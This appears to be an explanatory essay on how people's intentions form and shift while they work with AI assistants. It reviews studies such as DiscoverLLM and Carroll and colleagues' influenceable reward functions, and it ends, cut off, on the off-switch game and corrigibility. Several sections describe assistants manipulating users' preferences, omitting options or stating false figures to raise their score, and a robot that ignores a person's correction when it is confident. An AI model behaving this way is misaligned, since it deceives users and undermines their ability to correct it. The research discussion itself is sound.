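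*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train models for users who need to see options before they know what they want. In its example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so she asks for a "unique" tone, but when the assistant asks what kind, she can't say. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. She realizes only after seeing both that she wants an essay that reveals a lot about the writer but stays emotionally restrained.

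To train a model on such conversations, the researchers needed to know what the user would come to want. Real users can't say this in advance, so the researchers simulated users. They started from a finished piece of work, such as a short story, and had a language model list the specific requirements the piece met. The model then made the requirements more and more general and arranged them in trees. A broad requirement like "includes an animal" might branch into "includes a pet", which might branch into "includes a cat" and "pet in an indoor setting". A typical story, article or drawing produced five or six trees with about 27 requirements in all.

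At the start of a conversation, the simulated user knows only a few of the broadest requirements. She can discover a more specific one only if she already knows the one above it. Kim and colleagues write the rule as

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {new requirements within reach that the assistant's reply engages}

Iₜ is the set of requirements the user knows at turn t. A requirement is within reach if it is directly below one she knows. A reply engages a requirement by asking about it specifically or by showing her something that meets it. For example, if she knows that she wants a pet, a story with a cat in it will make her realize that she wants a cat. Asking "What type of pet?" does not help her realize this, because she may only state requirements that she has already discovered.

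Related options that aren't quite right also help, but more slowly. Each requirement has a hidden threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each such option contributes 0.25 towards it. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A reply with one story about a dog and another about a rabbit contributes 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. A hamster in the next reply contributes another 0.25, which is enough to pass it. She doesn't yet know that she wants a cat, but the idea begins to emerge, and she can now hint at it by asking for a different sort of pet.

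The assistant earns one point for every requirement the user discovers, minus a penalty for long replies:

reward = requirements discovered − min(0.001 × tokens over 250, 1)

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A 650-token reply that helps the user discover two requirements earns two points minus a length penalty of 0.4, for a score of 1.6. The penalty never exceeds one point, so a longer reply never scores lower if the extra length leads to another discovery.

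Kim and colleagues generated training conversations in which two models each proposed a reply at every turn and the simulator picked the better one. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on these conversations, then tested the models in new five-turn conversations. The scores below measure how many hidden requirements the simulated users discovered, on a scale from 0 to 100 that excludes requirements that every model found or that none did.

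| Task | Llama, best untrained or rival version | Llama, best DiscoverLLM version | Qwen, best untrained version | Qwen, best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The training helped in five of the six cases. Llama did not improve at technical writing. The researchers think this is because news articles share conventions that a model has to get right first, and their model kept varying those conventions. The finished work also met only about a third of the most specific requirements that at least one model met.

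Simply telling the models to help users find out what they wanted had mixed effects. Qwen responded by offering concrete options, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2 to 39.0. Llama mainly asked clarifying questions, and its drawing score fell from 45.6 to 40.0. The researchers had built simulated users who couldn't answer open questions, so the result shows how much clarifying questions lower an assistant's score with such users. It doesn't show whether real undecided users are also unable to answer them.

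Kim and colleagues also checked how an assistant trained this way handles people who already know what they want. They used another group's simulated users, who had a complete document in mind but hadn't described it. The DiscoverLLM version of Llama came closer to the intended document than the alternatives did, so learning to explore doesn't seem to have made it worse at ordinary clarification.

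They also recruited 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions to explore. If the groups were of equal size, those percentages are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the difference between DiscoverLLM and the untrained model is one person. The comments are more informative. Users of the untrained model said it followed commands but repeated itself and made only small changes. Some DiscoverLLM users felt it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found the options overwhelming or complained that it had deleted an idea they only wanted adjusted.

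### What the tree leaves out

Kim and colleagues present their work as help for people who have not yet formed an intention, but their simulated users already have a complete one. The tree exists before the conversation starts, though the simulated user can't see it. The researchers acknowledge that they model discovery and not construction, and that "the assistant can only surface possibilities users are already disposed toward". In the terms of the older debate, DiscoverLLM is a fixed-goal model, much like the gambling machines whose payouts the player has yet to learn.

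The researchers also build the trees by working backwards from a finished story, so they treat everything in it as something the user wanted all along. Flint's wind monitor raised the same problem.

The order in which an assistant shows options matters less for a simulated user than the formed-goal view suggests it may for a real one. Given enough turns, the simulated user ends up with the same goal for the story whatever order the options came in. A real user who would have been equally happy with a cat or a parrot may go on to want a sleepy indoor scene if she sees the cat first and likes it, or a pirate ship if she sees the parrot first. To model her, the simulator would have to let each choice create new branches, and there would then be no finished tree to score the assistant against.

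The simulated user's list of requirements can only grow. She can't decide that she no longer wants an animal, just as Flint could never have dropped the company under this rule. Kim and colleagues checked how often people reversed a requirement in their 75 real conversations. A language model flagged possible reversals, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They found a real reversal in 4 conversations (5.3%). One person switched from fantasy to a story grounded in reality, and another asked for free verse and then wanted it to rhyme.

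That is reasonable support for ignoring reversals in short writing tasks, although nobody checked the conversations that the language model didn't flag. It is much weaker evidence about engineering projects. The participants were paid to write something on a topic from a list and took about 15 minutes on average. They had no customers and no prototype that could fail. The count also leaves out cases where someone settled an open detail for the first time. The person in the essay example ended up with a standard for tone that she couldn't have stated at the start, but she would not have been counted because she never contradicted herself.

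### Standards that move during grading

People revise their standards when they have to judge a machine's output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this among software practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), two years before DiscoverLLM. Developers whose product uses a language model may need to check thousands of outputs, so they write criteria and automate the checks. Shankar and colleagues built a tool that suggested criteria, had developers mark some outputs as good or bad, and chose the automatic checks that best matched those marks.

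Nine practitioners tried it, mostly on a prompt that had a language model pick out the people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by requiring every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most entities. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what those criteria are by grading.

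Some of this drift looks like people stating aims they already had. All the participants had a criterion that the output should not contain hashtags. For "#Nike", one wanted the tool to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted Nike without the hash sign. They had described these different standards in nearly the same words, and the tool gave both of them a check that only looked for the hash sign.

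The change from "all" to "most" is harder to classify. The two practitioners may always have been willing to tolerate a few exceptions and had put their rule too strictly, or they may have lowered their standard because they saw what the model could do. Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as reinterpreting criteria to better fit the model's behaviour, which suggests the second reading. Lowering a standard in this way resembles the shaping effect in the coffee-mug auctions.

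One participant also said twice that they had graded an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades. Any system that learns from grades would treat this as new evidence for the old standard, just when the person had begun to doubt it. It might therefore help for other tools to ask users whether their earlier grades still stand. The tool in this study let people change their grades, but they had to start a new round of grading to add a criterion.

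The study was small, and the researchers gave most participants their task. People who care about the product might start with firmer standards or find more to disagree with. Two participants found it very useful to grade some outputs before choosing any criteria, but people who graded first still refined their criteria as they went on.

### Do suggestions lead people to better problems?

*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with designers that found no sign that LLMs help people reframe problems, even though LLMs can produce endless options and people may work out what they want by looking at options. Reframing is what the best litter-bin designers did when they reinterpreted their brief. For example, if office workers complain that the lifts are slow, and faster lifts would be unsafe, a designer who sees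 the problem as boredom can improve the waiting area instead.

The researchers gave 280 people with design experience one of three problems, such as an office team that had grown too big to agree on where to have lunch. Some worked alone. Others had GPT-4o suggest new ways to see the problem, chatted with it freely, or worked with it through a nine-step method based on Dorst's research. Everyone submitted two reframed versions of the problem, and 15 participants who had done well on a quiz about reframing later rated some of these versions for novelty and usefulness.

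The ratings did not differ significantly between people who had used the model and people who had not, or between the ways of using it. Among people who used the model, those who had done well on the quiz produced more novel versions than the rest, and no such gap appeared among people working alone. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model widened the gap between experts and novices. But only 18 experts worked alone, so a similar gap in that group would have been harder to detect.

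The researchers also conclude that using language models for reframing has no benefit, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. The researchers also excluded people who were assigned to use the model but didn't, so the groups they compared were no longer quite random. And the study used GPT-4o, the best public model in August 2024, so its results are only weak evidence about what current models can do.

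The participants rated the model's support for their creative work fairly highly, even though it made no measurable difference to the results. The people who enjoyed using DiscoverLLM may likewise have finished without a better aim. But Shin and colleagues asked whether strangers found a reframed problem novel and useful, not whether the designer had come closer to something she wanted. An assistant could help Flint realize that he wanted a hobby, and experts might still rate that idea low for novelty.

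### Coding agents and the full specification

These difficulties matter more when the assistant does more of the work before anyone looks at it. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and tests, and work through many steps by itself. Its users must decide how much to settle before it starts. Some would write a full specification first, and others would start with a rough request and correct the agent as it goes.

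Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with a full specification than with the same instruction split across several messages. Across their coding, database, arithmetic and tool-use tasks, it scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 when it came in pieces. They tried two repairs. The score rose to 65.3 when the simulated user repeated everything so far at each turn, and to 76.6 when one final message restated the whole task. The same pieces in a single opening message gave 90.9, so most of the remaining loss seems to come from the earlier conversation, with its wrong attempts. A user who has corrected an agent many times would probably do better to collect the requirements she has settled on and give them to a new agent than to keep correcting the old one.

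But a specification can contain only what its author has decided. The simulated users had a complete instruction to divide up, whereas the practitioners who graded tweets could not have written down all their criteria at the start. If Flint has to fill in a field for the age of a reading before he has decided on one, he will guess, and the agent will have no way to tell that guess from the things he is sure of.

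According to Ram and colleagues, almost none of the systems they reviewed distinguish a tentative wish from a firm commitment, and the systems act on nearly everything a user says. The researchers suggest that a system could preview what the user probably wants but hasn't committed to, and carry out only what she has committed to. A specification could support this if its author marked each detail as settled, indeterminate or underconstrained. Flint, for example, might write that the battery must last a month (settled), that ten minutes is a guess and he wants to see the alternatives (indeterminate), and that the colours are up to the agent (underconstrained).

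A specification marked like this doesn't have to be finished before the work begins. The user can write down what she knows, look at a prototype, and write a new version for the next attempt. That keeps the advantage of a single complete message and lets her change her mind between messages.

Old code can still mislead an agent about what the user wants. Ram and colleagues describe systems that keep the user's intention only in the thing they are making, so that it fades with each revision. In software, an intention the user has abandoned can also survive in the code. If Flint gives up on the company, a new specification may not mention customers, but the code will still have customer accounts and a billing page, and a fresh agent could reasonably assume that he wants to keep them. Automated tests are even more likely to preserve old intentions, because an agent that works until every test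 passes is working toward the standards that the tests' writers had when they wrote them.

Terry and colleagues propose ways for the user to step in before the agent produces a result. The agent could list the libraries it plans to use, or outline its program in near-English that she can edit before it writes the real code. She may well notice then that the outline deletes old readings, and decide to keep them. The outline gives her something definite to react to and is far less work to change than a finished program. But it only helps with details that show up in an outline, so it wouldn't help her judge whether a display feels cluttered.

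### Longer runs and fewer looks

As agents work for longer without help, the user has fewer chances to react. Suppose an agent makes ten choices an hour that its user would have an opinion about if she saw them. If she checks every hour, she has ten choices to review at a time, but after an eight-hour run she has eighty, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. If she dislikes the third, changing it may mean redoing most of the day's work.

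She may also never learn that there was a choice. One system in Ram and colleagues' review, agentAR, builds and deploys a whole augmented-reality application from a spoken description, and it settles structure and implementation that the user never specified. For an underconstrained detail, this is just what she wants. For an indeterminate one, it takes away the moment at which she would have formed a view. Kim and colleagues add that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished result, so she may accept a choice that she would have rejected in a sketch. (Whether she has then been helped or steered is a separate question.)

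Interrupting users more often may not help. Questions are useful when the user has an answer, but an agent that asks about a detail the user hasn't decided will often get an invented one. It would do better to build two quick versions of that part and continue with work that doesn't depend on the choice. Waiting for the user's decision makes the most sense when the choice would be hard to reverse, such as how to store years of wind readings.

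Long runs can also give people more to react to. If an agent can produce a working program overnight, its user can see a whole prototype every morning, when she might once have waited a month for one. She can ask for three versions and keep none of them. If she learns what she wants by seeing finished things, a complete program she feels free to discard may help her more than a week of questions about an unfinished one.

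Much depends on where the surprises come from. Flint's came from the wind, the phone network and the hobbyists, and an agent could have finished all of his software in an afternoon without encountering any of them. If it had then added accounts, billing and support for a thousand monitors, it would have built a great deal on an intention that Flint hadn't yet tested in the field. If it had stopped at one working monitor, he could have carried it up the hill the next day and had his first surprise a month earlier.

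## When the AI system influences what the person wants

An assistant that shows Flint three displays for his wind monitor may help him work out which one he wants. But its choice of those three also affects what he ends up wanting. If developers score the assistant by how satisfied he is at the end, it can get a high score either by giving him what he wants or by getting him to want something easier to provide.

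An AI system can learn to influence what a person wants without anyone planning it, because training favours whatever behaviour scored well. DiscoverLLM gave its assistant a point for each requirement the simulated user discovered, which was fairly safe because the researchers had fixed the requirements beforehand. With a real user, an assistant could earn the same point by getting the user to adopt a requirement that it can easily meet. A system that tracks changes in the user's goals would then follow the new goal correctly, without detecting that it had caused the change.

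### A reward function that the machine can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues at UC Berkeley propose a model for this problem. Unlike in the assistance game, the machine's actions can change θ. The rule for what happens next is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here, s is the state of the world, θ is the person's state of mind, and a is the machine's action. T gives the probability of each combination of next world state s′ and next state of mind θ′. θ includes anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be worth 6 to someone on Monday and 2 on Friday.

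A designer could include θ in the state of the world, but would still have to decide whether to use the person's judgement on Monday or on Friday. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a machine can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, or do nothing. Bob would hate the theories at first and score seeing them −100. But seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further showing +100. If the machine adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total for converting him returns to zero at the second step and is positive from the third.

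Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a class of simple models in which a person can adopt a second reward function and never return to the first. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, a machine that adds up the person's scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

The numbers don't show whether the influence is bad. Suppose Bob hates exercise, and the machine gets him to go running until he loves it. He could give the same scores, −100 and then +100, but most people would think the machine had helped him.

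### Scoring by the first aim, the last or the current one

Suppose Flint wants a monitor that survives on an exposed hill. His assistant writes good software but can do little about the frame, so its honest help is worth 6 points a week to him. It could instead persuade him to care mainly about a handsome phone app with wind forecasts. The app would be worth 10 points a week by his new aim, but only 2 by his old one. In the first week of persuasion, he still has the old aim. Over five weeks, the totals are:

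| Whose aim sets the score | Honest help | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Flint's first aim | 30 | 10 |
| Flint's last aim | 30 | 50 |
| Flint's current aim, week by week | 30 | 42 |

Scoring by the last aim favours persuasion, because it measures even the first week against the aim the assistant talked him into. When scoring by the current aim, the better option depends on how long the project lasts. Over one week, honest help scores 6 and persuasion scores 2. Over two weeks, both score 12, and over anything longer, persuasion scores higher.

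In this example, only scoring by the first aim always favours honest help. But suppose the assistant just suggests that Flint spend a weekend at the flying site, without persuading him of anything. He learns there that paragliders decide at home whether to drive out, so a forecast is more useful to them than a reading from the hill. He now wants the app, which is again worth 10 by his new aim and 2 by his old one. A developer who scores by the first aim would train the assistant not to suggest the weekend.

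A reward function learned from Flint's answers in the first week contains his mistakes about paragliders as well as what he wanted, so scoring by it would discourage the weekend. This is true even if, as a defender of fixed goals could argue, he wanted to be useful to paragliders all along and the app should have scored 10 from the start.

Carroll and colleagues call this problem *lock-in*. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user approves of at the start and then maximizes that. If he approves of unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

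Scoring by a person's first aim can also cause a change the person regrets. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that scores by his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts.

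| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | Can make it worth changing the person early on |
| Final reward | The person's, at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's, at the start | Locks in first aims, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person as they would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
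| Constrained real-time reward | The person's, at each moment, but the machine must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often leaves nothing for the machine to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's, one step at a time | Limits what the machine can do, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Whichever one the designer thinks is correct | The designer has to choose, and the machine may still push the person away from it |
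| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often leaves nothing for the machine to do |

Some of these objectives resemble those of existing systems. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time is close to optimizing real-time reward. On one reading, reinforcement learning from human feedback is close to optimizing final reward, because people compare a model's replies after reading them. They can prefer a reply because it flatters them or hides information.

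Myopic reward would have kept Flint's assistant from using persuasion, because persuasion earns less reward than the alternative over a single week. But misleading headlines get clicks immediately and reduce readers' trust in a site later. A system that plans only one step ahead will use them, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid them. So no single planning length is safe for every kind of influence.

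ParetoUD is the most cautious notion. The machine's behaviour must be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Of the behaviours that pass, the machine picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. Suppose Flint would score 4 by his old aim and 3 by the new one if he worked alone. Honest help would score 6 and 5, so it passes. Persuasion fails because it scores only 2 by the old aim, and the weekend at the flying site fails for the same reason.

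Even honest help may be ruled out, because aims that only manipulation could produce can also block it. Suppose the assistant could talk Flint into hating the whole project. Judged by the aim he would then have, helping with the project would be worse than doing nothing, so the assistant would have to do nothing, even though Flint doesn't have that aim and might never have it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They support this with toy examples, which show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes it, which makes the result more worrying because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a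 theory of whose preferences count.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population. It warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences will become more and more misaligned as conditions change, and examines how this depends on the strength of the alignment, people's social connections and how much people differ. An engineering firm could have this problem on a small scale if its AI assistant learned from old projects and kept steering new staff toward the standards of people who had left.

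### How much answers change without persuasion

Two of the eight notions compare how a person changes with how they would have changed without the machine. To use them, a designer has to know how much people's answers vary without it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a moral judgement. The researchers showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption before diagnosis.

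People could take part in five sessions over about two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time. Someone who chose the same patient eight of the ten times they saw a pair would have a figure of 20%.

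Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the features were more evenly split. Similarly, people in the pricing experiments were surer of what they preferred than of how much they would give up for it.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (correlation −0.12). The researchers then divided people into four groups by whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were each more or less stable than the median. Predictive models trained on each person's own answers were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were less stable on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the less stable group also increased with the number of questions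 since training.

Some of this may be noise. A person who answers inconsistently gives the model worse data and is harder to predict, even if their values stay the same. The growing errors are better evidence of real change, though they don't show what caused it.

The people who answered repeated questions consistently came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a machine should learn from their earlier answers, or they may have worked out which features mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

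The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and no assistant was trying to persuade them. If Flint reverses one choice in ten during two weeks with an assistant, he might have reversed as many without it.

Designers may also influence people's answers on purpose so that the answers are easier to learn from. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies this for three models of how people compare outcomes. The study assumes that a true reward function exists, and teaching people to answer more consistently could make that function easier to find. But if an engineer hasn't decided how to trade off brightness against battery life, teaching her a way to compare lamps may make that decision for her.

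### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes happen. She considers a change legitimate if the way it came about gives it authority, even if it isn't a change for the better.

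Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley watches a stream of jazz videos chosen by a recommender system. She thinks the important difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult's methods badly weakened Elsa's ability to stop. Finley is in between, because nobody coerced them, but the system served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

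One reader objected that people sometimes have good reason to accept a change they can't stop halfway, just as someone on a hanging bridge may be safer if they can't stop in the middle. Ammann accepted that her criterion would rule out some good changes, but thought dropping it risked allowing much worse ones.

She also warns that AI systems can prevent legitimate changes in what people want. Once people write down what they value, they tend to pay less attention to everything else, as students may neglect their curiosity once they are graded. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent that her device must run for a month on one battery. The agent may never show her a version that lasts a week but weighs half as much, although seeing it might have changed her mind.

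Researchers need observable signs to apply the distinction to real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, lists some for moral views. Signs of distortion include later feeling "talked into" a position or resenting having deferred to the AI. Signs of legitimate development include pushing back, feeling clear or relieved, and saying "I've decided". The study's criteria also require explicit evidence that the AI caused the change or the regret. This requirement helps avoid false alarms but misses the most successful steering, because people don't complain about influence they never notice.

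### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model of Carroll and colleagues. They criticize ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test, so it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They accept that AI systems will influence people and propose five constraints on how they do so:

- *Inner coherence*: the system should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals and deeper values against one another.
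- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should not reject what happened when they look back on it.
- *Bounded influence*: the system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

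For bounded influence, they define a gap at each time t:

gap(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline

The gaps must total no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ. Suppose that without the assistant, Flint would give sturdiness a weight of 0.5 every week. With it, he gives weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 over five weeks. The gaps are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which total 0.7.

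The last two weeks use up more than half the budget even though his view has stopped changing. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but their formula limits the size of the gap. If δ were 0.1, Flint could never reach 0.7, even over ten years. The formula also does not distinguish between causes, so a change caused by a storm that the assistant helped him learn from would count as much as one caused by flattery.

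The baseline can make a big difference. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for a teaching system, since a good tutor also changes what students want. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to choose.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have persuaded the person who is looking back. Epistemic integrity helps by ruling out persuasion that relies on false claims. But someone can mislead another person using only true statements, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about a trade-off.

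### When many people move the same way

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, is concerned that AI can influence people even when it has no incentive to change them. *Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that generative AI also supplies intentions, contrary to the optimistic view of programming in which people supply an intention and the system turns it into software. Sarkar also argues that AI tends to make different people's work more alike, an effect he calls *mechanised convergence*.

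Sarkar cites a study of 758 consultants in which most of those who used ChatGPT kept about 90% of its response. The ChatGPT users as a group also produced less varied ideas than the consultants without it. In another study, with 293 participants, people who saw even one AI suggestion wrote stories closer to their group's average. But people may keep a suggestion because they don't mind that detail, so similar work doesn't prove that their intentions have changed. He also cites a study of 1,506 people who wrote with a language model that favoured one side of an issue. A survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted, which is more direct evidence that AI can influence what people think, though the study didn't test engineering goals.

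Sarkar notes that someone using the AI may experience it as a passive translator of their intentions, even if its influence on what people want is clear across a large group. Flint would be unlikely to notice if his assistant had suggested the same sort of product to a thousand other hobbyists.

His second argument is that the optimistic view takes the forming of intentions for granted. A carpenter's plans change when she has to work with the grain of the wood, and Sarkar thinks an AI system could provide useful resistance too, by acting as a critic or provocateur. A critic also influences people, but if an assistant says "I don't think anyone needs this app", Flint can see that it is pushing him and argue back.

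### Testing the marks of legitimacy

Suppose Flint first wants to put his monitors on remote hills, where paragliders have no other way to check the wind. After a month with an assistant, he wants them only on popular hills with good phone coverage. The assistant's developer scores it by the share of readings that arrive, so popular hills make a high score easier to get. The change could have come about in three ways:

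- *Full comparison*: the assistant charts the outages at each site, prices a satellite link, and explains what he would give up with each option.
- *Omission*: it shows him the same chart but never mentions the satellite link.
- *False figure*: it tells him that outages are twice as common as they are.

| Proposed mark of legitimacy | Full comparison | Omission | False figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| He could have stopped or turned back | Yes | Yes, but he had no reason to | Yes, but he had no reason to |
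| His preferences moved only a limited distance | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |
| His factual beliefs did not get worse | Yes | Yes, though he doesn't know about one option | No |
| He says "I've decided" | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| He stands by the change once he knows how it came about | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |

The last mark separates the three cases best. It is similar to telling engineers how the order of the facts affected their choices and then letting them reconsider. It works only if someone tells Flint about the satellite link before he orders parts for the popular hills and gets used to the idea. Even then, he may find reasons to defend the choice he has made, as people defended photographs of faces they had not chosen.

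Every assistant leaves something out, so an omission alone can't make a change in Flint's aim illegitimate. An omission matters more if the missing option would have served his original aim, and if leaving it out improved the assistant's score. The developer could test for this by training a second copy of the assistant that scores higher when Flint chooses remote hills. If only the second copy mentions the satellite link, the scoring has affected which options he sees.

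This test doesn't require anyone to know what Flint really wants. But if neither copy mentions an option, perhaps because hardly anyone has written about it, the test would miss it, even though Flint might still hear about it from a paraglider on the hill.

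## What an AI system should serve if intentions change

Suppose it is a Thursday in October, and a funding application for the wind-monitor company is due at midnight. In spring, Flint told his AI assistant to send every application as soon as it was ready, and this one is ready. But this month he has put off two calls with funders and worked on the frame instead. He has not yet decided to give up the company, but he will by the weekend.

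What the assistant should do depends on what we want it to serve.

| What the assistant serves | What it does with the application | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Flint's last instruction | Sends it | What he said in spring |
| His current intention, while staying open to correction | Asks him before sending it | What he intends tonight, and how sure it can be |
| What he would want after ideal reflection | Sends it or drops it, whichever a wiser Flint would choose | How he would change if he knew more and thought longer |
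| The norms of a good assistant | Reminds him of the deadline, mentions the missed calls and leaves the choice to him | What people can reasonably expect of an assistant |
| Something that he and the assistant should both align with | Helps him work out what the project is for | Hard to say |

### The last instruction

People can easily check whether an assistant has followed an instruction, which is a good reason to want one that does, especially if they don't trust a machine to guess what they haven't said. But Flint gave this instruction before he had pitched to anyone, and he didn't say what to do if he stopped liking the idea.

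*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a simpler case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Flint's case is harder because the assistant can't find out whether Flint wants a company by opening a box.

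An assistant that always obeys may also have a reason to influence which instructions it gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider a system whose reward R(s, c) depends on the state of the world, s, and on the current instruction, c. If the system cares about its total reward over time, it is maximizing

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Most funders say no, so the assistant may get more reward when Flint tells it to write code for a hobby project than when he tells it to find funders. If so, it has an incentive to talk him out of the company tonight, and it could do that while following every instruction he gives.

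As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt an idea of Thornley's and propose an assistant with incomplete preferences. It prefers one outcome to another only if Flint gives the same instructions at the same times in both. If he will drop the company on Saturday, it prefers doing good work before then to doing bad work. But it has no preference between him dropping the company on Saturday and never dropping it, so it has no reason to steer him toward either. It also has no reason to avoid steering him by accident. The researchers say it remains unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

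### Why a machine would accept correction

An assistant could instead serve whatever Flint intends now and let him correct, modify or stop it at any time. A disposition to allow this is called *corrigibility*. Corrigibility would be useful on Thursday, because Flint's intention is about to change and the assistant may already be wrong about it. But a machine that pursues a goal usually has a reason to avoid being stopped, since it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off.

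Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how uncertainty about the goal can outweigh that reason. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U.

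If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the benefit of every good action and avoids the harm of every bad one. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = expected value of waiting − the larger of (expected value of U, 0)

Suppose sending the application is worth 10 to Flint if he wants it sent and −10 if he doesn't. The table shows the average value of sending it immediately and of asking him first.

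| Chance that he wants it sent | Send at once | Ask, if his answers are always right | Ask, if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 8.99 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If Flint's answers are always right, asking is never worse than sending, but the benefit of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident and reaches zero at 100%. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is worse than sending whenever the assistant is more than 90% sure, because Flint is then more likely than the assistant to be wrong. The assistant ignores him because it is trying to do what is best for him, and nobody has to program it to disobey or protect itself.

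Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. A robot that is certain what an action is worth to a person has no reason to override her only if she is perfectly rational. They also work out the incentive when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × (how strongly her answers depend on U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

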